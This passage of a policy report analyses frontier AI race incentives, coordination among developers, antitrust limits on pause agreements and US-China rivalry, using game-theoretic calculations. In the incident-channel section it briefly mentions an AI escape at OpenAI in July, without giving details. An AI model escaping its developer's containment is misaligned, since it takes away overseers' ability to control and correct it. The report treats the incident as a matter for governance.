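As reported in the previous section, Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up was still just under twofold in August. Fist and Khan report more encouraging results from a project in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. Given five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. However, the comparison covers only one problem and two people, and AI is better suited to solving a problem where results can be scored than to deciding which problem to work on.

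Measurements conflict on whether any of this has made models improve faster. Fist and Khan cite Anthropic's report on Mythos 5, which suggests that the company's recent models are improving faster than its earlier ones did. They also note that Epoch AI's independent index of capabilities showed no recent speed-up as of August. That could be because research problems are getting harder as fast as research is speeding up, or because the models that benefited most have not been released yet.

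For one company to gain a decisive lead, the gap between companies would have to widen, and faster progress might not widen it, because everyone could speed up together. The lead changed 17 times in a little over two years, so the gap plainly had not widened by June, and OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter is further evidence against it. This evidence is limited because public rankings cover only public models. Fist and Khan say that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them, and those are the models that would speed up research. A developer could therefore be building a lead with unreleased models even while it trades first place with its rivals in the public rankings.

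Investors' valuations don't show how much being first is worth either. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) calculates that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $1.02 trillion in November, at the top of its price range. OpenAI was raising money at $1.25 trillion that month. Investors might expect both companies to do well in a huge market, but they might just as easily expect only one company to win and be investing in both because they don't know which it will be.

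### Why belief may be enough

A developer acts on what it expects, so a decisive lead can change its behaviour even if no such lead is possible. Suppose that a company thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the prize is real, that it would be worth $5 trillion, and that a delay for safety tests would cut the company's chance of winning it by 10 percentage points. The expected cost of the delay is

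0.05 × 0.10 × $5 trillion = $25 billion.

That is about 13 times the $1.9 billion of extra sales in the earlier example, so the prize is the company's biggest reason to hurry, even though the company sees only a 5 per cent chance that the prize exists.

A company that does not believe being first brings a decisive lead can still have reason to cut corners if its rival might believe it. Suppose the company thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival believes in a decisive lead, and expects any believer to cut corners. It can then be at most 60 per cent confident that the rival will take care. In the first section's stag hunt, it needs to be two-thirds confident to take care itself, so it should cut corners as well.

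But people who expect self-improvement to be powerful usually expect it to be dangerous too, which weakens the incentive to hurry. If the company in the example is worth $1 trillion, and skipping the tests adds 3 percentage points to its risk of losing everything, hurrying has an expected cost of $30 billion and the company should wait. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers have signed an open letter calling for tools to pace automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said in June that it would support a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. A company that fears both losing the race and winning it recklessly has something to gain from an agreement, because it is in a dilemma rather than in Deadlock.

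### Grade: partly met today, met for the expected future

A new model now earns a lot of money, but a company that comes second for a few months can recover, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have shown. The condition that being first is worth a lot is therefore only partly met. It would be fully met if one company kept the lead for a year, or if customers stayed with a former leader after a rival had clearly overtaken it. It would not be met if a late release cost a developer very little, which a company could show by publishing how a delayed release affected its sales.

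The grade for the future, which concerns what developers expect, is "met" with less confidence. Anthropic has said that it will lose without self-improvement. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in May that "all the leading labs are quite focused on" self-improving AI. There is less evidence about Meta and xAI. A company can pursue automated research merely because it is useful, so these plans do not prove that developers expect one winner to take everything. But the example above suggests that even a small chance of that would make them hurry.

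This grade should fall to "partly met" if AI comes to do most of the research at several developers and the gap between them still does not widen. The evidence up to early December 2026 would not support a grade of "met" if the question were whether a developer could actually gain a decisive lead.

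## How many frontier rivals there are and whether they can coordinate

A developer that fears losing a decisive lead has less reason to hurry if its rivals have agreed to wait too. Each extra company near the frontier makes such an agreement harder to reach and easier to break. The number of rivals could be from three to more than ten, depending on which companies count as rivals.

### Who counts as a rival

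Three companies released new top models in November 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Google followed on November 18 with Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Google's claim that Neon ranks first on a coding index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, which also mentions "remarkably positive" feedback on Neon. A lead at the frontier typically lasts about seven weeks, so all three companies are very probably within three months of the best model.

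It is harder to tell how far Meta and xAI are behind the leader. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker. If he meant all five developers, then all five are within six months of the leader, but he may have meant only the top three.

A twelve-month limit adds Chinese developers, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts about six to seven months behind. That estimate describes the best Chinese models, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu will not all be equally close, so the limit adds somewhere between one and about five companies. France's Mistral has far less computing power than the American companies and is probably more than twelve months behind.

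Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so six to seven months is also a rough estimate of how long it takes for a model as good as today's best to become free to download.

Weighting the companies by revenue gives a much smaller number. Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic would sell about $68 billion a year and OpenAI $40 billion. If they were the whole market, the sum would be 0.53, equivalent to 1.9 equal-sized companies.

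Google sells AI bundled with so much else that any figure for its AI revenue is a guess. If Google also sells $40 billion, and Meta and xAI sell $6 billion each, the index is 0.31, equivalent to 3.2 equal companies. If all three sell $12 billion each, the equivalent is 3.1 companies. Either way, the market is highly concentrated under the 2023 American merger guidelines, which set the threshold at 0.18 (1,800 on the regulators' scale). But a count based on revenue leaves out any company that gives its model away, and such a company can still break an agreement.

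Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for training, so a count of rivals by computing power has to be based on which companies can get enough of it. All five American developers can, and Amazon and Microsoft own enough data centres to join them. Some of these companies depend on competitors for computing power. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Elon Musk's data centres. Mowshowitz thinks SpaceX, which owns xAI, should "probably give up and serve the compute". If it did, there would be one fewer developer but just as much computing power.

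When judging whether rivals can coordinate, the best rule is to count every developer that could reach the agreed limit before the agreement expires. The number of rivals therefore depends on how long the agreement has to last.

| Rule | Who qualifies in early December 2026 | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Within three months of the best model | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Within six months | The same three, and perhaps Meta and xAI | 3 to 5 |
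| Within twelve months | The American five and the best Chinese developers | 6 to 10 |
| Revenue, as equal-sized companies | Mostly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | About 3 |
| Access to enough computing power, outside China | The American five, Amazon, Microsoft | 7 |
| Could break a three-month agreement | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, perhaps Meta and xAI | 3 to 5 |
| Could break an agreement lasting several years | All of the above, Mistral and companies that do not exist yet | More than 10 |

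### What each extra rival does to an agreement

Suppose several companies promise to hold back, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep it is 73 per cent with three companies (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 53 per cent with six. For six companies to have a 90 per cent chance of all keeping their word, each would need a chance of more than 98 per cent.

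The assumption that each company acts independently is unrealistic. A sudden advance or a strong Chinese release would tempt all of them at once, and one company's breach gives the rest an excuse. The number of companies matters less as their reasons for breaking the promise overlap more. Suppose there is an 8 per cent chance of a shock that makes everyone break the promise, and that each company still keeps it 90 per cent of the time overall. The chance that every company keeps the promise is then 81 per cent with six companies and 86 per cent with three.

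An agreement may also survive one company cheating, perhaps because that company is too far behind to worry the others. If it can, the chance that an agreement among six independent companies lasts rises from 53 to 89 per cent.

These sums treat each company's reliability as fixed, but having more rivals also makes cheating more tempting. Economists show this with a repeated pricing game, in which *n* companies agree to charge a high price and split the profit equally. A company that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a dollar of profit in the next period is worth today. Counting the whole profit in one period as 1, a company that keeps the agreement earns (1/*n*)/(1 − δ) over time and a cheat earns 1, so the agreement can hold only if

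δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

That requires a discount factor of 0.5 with two companies and 0.83 with six.

A "period" here is the time the others take to notice a breach and respond, so quick detection is more valuable than a small number of rivals. If companies value profit a year away at 80 per cent of profit today, and a breach goes unnoticed for a year, the agreement can hold among at most five of them. If they detect the breach within a month, the discount factor per period rises to about 0.98, and the agreement can hold among at most 54.

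The pricing game leaves out the main danger in AI, which is that a cheat might win for good. Let *w* be the chance that a company that breaks the agreement gains a permanent lead and keeps the whole profit forever. The agreement then holds only if

(1 − δ) + *w*δ ≤ 1/*n*.

| Number of companies | All keep the promise, acting independently | All keep it, with the shared shock | Lowest workable discount factor | Highest workable *w*, if δ is 0.9 |
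|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 0.67 | 26% |
| 6 | 53% | 81% | 0.83 | 7% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 0.90 | 0% |

The last column is the most relevant to frontier AI. Three companies could sustain a slowdown even if each thought cheating had a one-in-four chance of winning everything, but six could not if each thought the chance was one in ten. The number of rivals therefore matters most if recursive self-improvement can produce a decisive lead.

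### Which rivals have to join

A slowdown must include the companies that could otherwise overtake its members before it ends. If the members cut their pace to a fraction *s* of normal and an outsider *m* months behind continues at full speed, the outsider catches up after *m*/(1 − *s*) months. When the members work at half speed, a company two months behind catches up in four months, and one six and a half months behind takes 13. When the members work at three-quarters speed, those companies take eight and 26 months.

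A slowdown can therefore last more than a few months only if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all join. To last much longer than that, it also needs Meta and xAI. After a year or two, depending on how sharply the others slow down, it needs Chinese developers as well. Amodei accepted a version of this in his first pacing essay, where he wrote that pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

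But the formula assumes that an outsider's speed does not depend on the leaders. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and buy the same training material more cheaply, so they lose some of that help when the leaders slow down. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily having a deal with China.

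In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He believes making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He and ChinaTalk could disagree about whether China has to join even if they agreed on how fast the followers move, because the answer also depends on how much time safety research needs.

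If an open-weight developer breaks an agreement even once by releasing a model, it can't reverse the breach, because nobody can recall released weights. Other companies can restore the limits on a model after breaking an agreement.

### What the companies and their staff have tried

The July 2026 open letter from employees, mentioned in the previous section, does not bind their employers, and it asks for pacing tools, which is easier than asking for an immediate slowdown. But the signatories work for rival developers, so the wish for restraint extends beyond one company. They also have some leverage, because good AI researchers are hard to replace.

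In his first pacing essay, on September 12, Amodei asked rivals in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress (Cheng, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, 2026). This was the second of three steps. The first was to let in embedded evaluators, which Anthropic could do alone, and the third was for democratic governments to work with authoritarian ones. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, but names nobody from Meta or a Chinese company among those who did.

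Their agreement committed them to very little. Altman promised to admit evaluators, and Musk replied only "Dario is right". Google released its four Gemini 4 models over the following months, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Research may have slowed despite these releases, but nobody has shown that it has.

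All five American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Common audits could help with a later agreement on the pace of development, because they would let rivals check one another. But the Accord is voluntary, and none of those measures limits how fast a company can develop AI.

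In mid-November, Altman was asked whether Anthropic was developing AI safely. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* quotes his answer: "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." He blamed a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called for shared standards. He and Anthropic's leader, who run the two largest AI companies by revenue, had by then been agreeing in public for two months, but Altman still could not tell what Anthropic was doing.

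Amodei's second essay, on November 30, relied much less on rivals' goodwill. He argued that only a law would make all of them comply, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The main joint limit he proposes is a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer can use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait on its own.

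Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that both figures are highly uncertain. He finds the idea promising but wants a longer wait and caps on the computing power companies use for AI research.

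A waiting period is fairly easy to define in a contract or a law because it has a start date and an end date. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether it keeps to the 14-day wait, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. Embedded evaluators could largely settle the first complaint by checking the dates, but the dispute over what counts as safety work would remain.

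Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied the same day with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits, which society could relax over time, on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They also proposed requiring developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

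They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones, and lower is better. OpenAI has disclosed how its figure has improved and asked other developers to do the same. A single published number would help rivals, who now have to guess at each other's progress. But perplexities are comparable only if everyone tests on the same text in the same way. Perplexity could also miss gains from later training, when a model learns to carry out tasks instead of predicting text. OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests.

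The two proposals overlap more than the companies' rivalry would suggest. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists safety thresholds among Amodei's five principles too. If both companies mean what they say, they want thresholds and disagree only about how to measure them. That is a much easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma, because each would rather accept the other's measure than have none. As of early December, no public agreement limits how fast any frontier developer can proceed.

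Whether a conditional promise to pause ever takes effect can depend on its wording. In June, Anthropic offered to support a pause if several developers stopped. Tech Trenches says the offer applied only if every rival joined, and dismisses it as "a pledge that never has to be kept". That criticism would be fair if one holdout anywhere in the world could cancel the pause. Anthropic's condition is easier to meet, but someone would still have to decide which developers are enough.

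### When an agreement to be careful is illegal

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to coordinate by contract. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically ("per se"), including deals between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to pause development looks a lot like a restriction on output.

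*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses four kinds of pause that the researchers Alaga and Schuett proposed. In each, developers stop certain work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| Kind of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
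| Pausing agreement | The companies sign a contract to pause if any model fails | Considerable, and courts could condemn it automatically |
| Mutual auditor | Each company agrees separately with the same auditor to pause when told that any company's model has failed | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests make a rule-of-reason argument more plausible |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

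Private arrangements that give rivals more assurance also carry more legal risk for the company. Only a law avoids this trade-off, which is another reason Amodei changed his approach. The Frontier Act, introduced in Congress in July, could have that effect. It would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN.

Companies that slow down in parallel after reading each other's essays face less antitrust risk than companies that agree to slow down, since courts have refused to treat unspoken coordination alone as a violation. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that gets close to human-level AI first. Felstead thinks a promise to stop competing could be OpenAI's decision alone, but assisting a rival presumably requires the rival's consent, which could turn the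 promise into an illegal agreement.

Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter companies even from agreements that courts would uphold. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that this uncertainty may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their joint tests in 2025 to public models. Two existing laws protect some forms of collaboration, but neither covers an agreement to pause. One protects joint research but excludes agreements that restrict output, and the other protects only the sharing of information about cyber threats. Felstead proposes amending the first to allow pauses that respond to a specific risk, have a time limit and are open to review.

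He also suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC issue new guidance on collaboration between competitors, since they withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024. Guidance would be quicker than a law but weaker, because states and private companies, including customers, could still bring antitrust cases even if the federal government promised not to.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, and links the effort to Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The exemption had probably dropped out of the bill by September, because Gold was by then describing it in the past tense. Amodei has since asked for a narrow waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance from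 lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, who suspect a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". One test of a company's sincerity would be whether it uses the existing procedure, which lets any group of developers describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask how the law would apply. Felstead considers this burdensome, but the burden would be small for companies that think the risk is catastrophic. A narrow exemption could also allow companies to discuss safety tests without allowing them to decide together when to release products, a permission much more open to abuse.

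### Would fewer developers be safer?

A smaller group does better in all the calculations above and in most of the race models in the second section. If Meta and xAI gave up, the remaining American developers would find it easier to agree on a pace and to notice a breach. On that view, the government should allow mergers and perhaps encourage them.

But the companies that remained would have enormous power. Altman and Brockman write that competition "gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". This argument serves their company, which competes with the market leader, but it is still reasonable. Three companies that are allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products may find it easy to agree on prices as well. They would also control a technology that governments, hospitals and armies depend on.

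The companies that want a slowdown also stand to gain from one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. He also objects to letting the industry police itself. A slowdown that holds every company to the same pace also preserves the leader's lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that if rules apply only to developers with large legal teams, those developers will write the rules and shut out newcomers.

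Competitors can test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, which helps keep them honest. A company with no rivals would lose that check. If every hospital used the same model, its faults would affect all of them.

The case for mergers is weaker than it first appears, even if safety is all that matters. Cutting the number of developers from six to three raises the chance that all keep a promise from 53 to 73 per cent if they act independently, but only from 81 to 86 per cent in the example with a shared shock. Finding a breach within a month instead of a year helps an agreement more than removing half of its members, without giving the remaining companies a monopoly. A merger between American companies also does not remove competition from the open-weight developers half a year behind them. Better checks for breaches should therefore come first, and an antitrust exemption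 should cover only what those checks require.

### Grade: partly met

One condition for a race to the bottom is that there are too many rivals for an agreement to hold. "Partly met" is a fair grade for this condition. Three companies lead, which is few enough for a workable agreement, and all three have publicly supported a slowdown, so the condition is not clearly met for a slowdown of a few months. It is met for a slowdown of several years, because more than ten companies could break the agreement and some of them publish their models for anyone to download.

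The rating should rise to "met" if two or more other developers come within three months of the leader, or if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google openly rejects a common limit that the other two have accepted. It should fall to "not met" if those three accept a binding limit that an outsider checks and if the best open-weight models also fall more than a year behind. The count of three leaders can also go out of date quickly, since most observers in 2023 would have named only OpenAI.

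## How hostile the United States and China are over AI

A slowdown lasting years would have to include Chinese developers, who are unlikely to join if the Chinese and American governments each see AI as a prize the other must not win. The hostility condition concerns this attitude, which race models call enmity. Nobody can measure enmity directly, so an assessor has to infer it from what the two governments say they want, what they refuse to sell each other, how their armed forces use AI, and what they tell each other about safety.

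Cooperation between two governments is a poor measure of how hostile they are. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 because neither wanted to start a nuclear war by accident, but each still thought the other's victory would be a disaster. Disputes between companies are also weak evidence of hostility between their countries, since a Chinese start-up that copies an American model may be acting only for itself.

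### What each government says it wants

The American government openly treats AI as a race. Its national AI plan is called "Winning the Race" (80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*). On November 20, President Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, his administration's name for AI in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). Frudd also reports that Trump wants "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and believes Xi Jinping wants them too.

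American speeches are an unreliable source on Chinese aims. Before meeting Xi in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement at the White House that AI must always stay under human control. Xi repeated the point in Shenzhen on November 19, according to the only sentence about AI in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

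In 2017, the Chinese government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That goal doesn't require racing to superintelligence, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear bent on doing so. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China would spend ten years catching up in chips, accept models that lag by a year or two, and compensate by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. The essay infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise the lag would worry them more. This inference is weak, because a government short of chips might choose the same strategy whatever it believed.

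China's own rules are better evidence of its priorities. Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The assessment mostly covers what the model says, including whether it produces politically forbidden content. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they would not cover a self-improving system used only inside a laboratory.

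Some Chinese developers describe more ambitious goals than Chinese officials do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward superintelligence. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang Jie of Zhipu replied that it "won't take that long", according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. These companies have a reason to sound ambitious because they need investors and recruits, and their goals do not show what Beijing wants.

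### Chips, copying and spying

The American government's most clearly hostile policy is its export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Many Chinese developers responded by renting computing power abroad, mostly in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. A new rule requires certain overseas data centres to get a licence before they rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. It took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met. Some operators already providing such services have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

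The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's Treasury is therefore running the safety talks with China while tightening the restrictions.

The ban still allows China to buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. But Mint reports that Beijing has in effect blocked these imports to push its companies towards Chinese chips. A government that expected the race to end within two years would probably take every chip it could get, so the block is some evidence that China is planning for a longer contest.

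China's hostile acts have mostly been responses to American ones. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. China also has strong leverage because it had only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November.

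The dispute over distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, is mainly between companies. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI linked part of an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model. ChinaTalk describes a campaign by Alibaba involving 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. These accusations are against developers, not the Chinese state. But Bessent has since called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers use them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

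Suspicion of spying has also made American policy stricter. The November rule followed a scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a woman some American media called a suspected Chinese spy. AFP could not verify that claim.

### Soldiers and machines

The American and Chinese armed forces both want AI to help them make decisions faster. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the People's Liberation Army hopes to gain an advantage by acting faster than its adversaries. The United States plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. Goldstein presumes that the targets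 were China and Iran.

Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions it. There is a precedent from 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described that as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI as of July 2026. Their militaries have also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

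### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments first held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The talks lapsed after the American presidency changed hands. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported talks in September, shortly before Xi's state visit.

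At the end of that visit, both governments announced a permanent dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
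| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" | The same |

Neither government promised to limit anything. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Stan also points out that the White House did not define an incident. In earlier talks, the United States had proposed alerts for national security threats. Limiting alerts to such threats might exclude an escape like the one at OpenAI in July, even though Chinese developers could learn a lot from it about preventing their own.

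It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI there, but the Chinese account of their meeting mentions no round of the dialogue, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session. If the leaders' conversation was the exchange, the two governments met the deadline, but there is no sign that they shared any test methods.

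Chinese specialists have modest hopes for the talks. One specialist quoted by AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow projects, such as joint exercises and a way to report incidents. She also warns that one side could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. An incident channel would reduce that risk even between bitter rivals, so it is weak evidence that hostility is low. It shows that both governments fear an accident, but not that either could accept the other's victory.

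### How far behind China is

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the new restrictions could widen the gap to nine months.

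These estimates rely on public models. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Chinese companies tend to release their best models sooner than Anthropic and OpenAI do.

The gap is more likely to grow than shrink in 2027. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but may not do so until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the time between the company's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented computing power makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Mint. The outcome depends heavily on whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs.

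### What slowing down would do to the gap

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. It starts with the Institute for Progress's estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Judging by past progress, that should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation shortens China's lag by about 6.5 months. Adding that to the observed gap of about seven months gives 13.5.

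Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power corresponds to about 3.25 months. At that rate, American developers would lose only 3.25 months of their lead if they gave up half of their computing power, and 6.5 months if they gave up three-quarters. China would fall back by slightly less than three months if it lost all its rented and smuggled computing power.

ChinaTalk considers two ways to slow down. Limiting developers' computing power or their use of AI in research would reduce the American lead, probably without eliminating it. Holding back finished models from release would probably preserve the true gap between the two countries and might widen it, but ChinaTalk acknowledges that this does not slow the growth of capabilities.

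The least certain step is converting computing power into months of lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so a doubling is worth 3.6 to 7.2 months. At the upper end, American developers who gave up half their computing power would lose their whole lead over China.

The estimate of how much distillation contributes is also shaky, because it is based on little evidence, including experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model. Chinese developers may have caught up partly by using their chips more efficiently, a skill they would keep if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that developers with less computing power have no obvious advantage in finding more efficient methods, since they can run fewer experiments. That is a good reason to doubt that efficiency explains most of the catching up, but it could still explain some.

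American companies may also have stopped much of the copying already. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If Anthropic is right, China's lag should grow even without a slowdown, and a slowdown would deprive China of less help than ChinaTalk assumes. Chinese companies could also still learn from models that American companies have already released.

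### How much delay the lead can buy

The previous section's catch-up formula treated an outsider's speed as fixed. Suppose instead that a share *d* of China's speed comes from following American progress and falls in proportion when American developers slow down. If they work at a fraction *s* of full speed, the gap closes by (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) months every month. By the time China draws level, a lead of *m* months has allowed a total delay of

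*m*/(1 − *d*).

The total is the same whether American developers slow down a little for a long time or a lot for a short time. With a lead of 6.5 months, it comes to:

| Share of China's speed that comes from following | Total delay before China draws level | How long half speed could last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| A half | 13 months | 26 months |
| Three-quarters | 26 months | 52 months |
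| Nine-tenths | 65 months | 130 months |

It seems reasonable to guess from ChinaTalk's figures that about half of China's speed comes from following, although the figures measure how far following has brought China, which is not quite the same thing. If that guess is right, the United States could delay by about a year without an agreement. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. A five-year delay would require almost nine-tenths of China's speed to come from following, which seems far too high.

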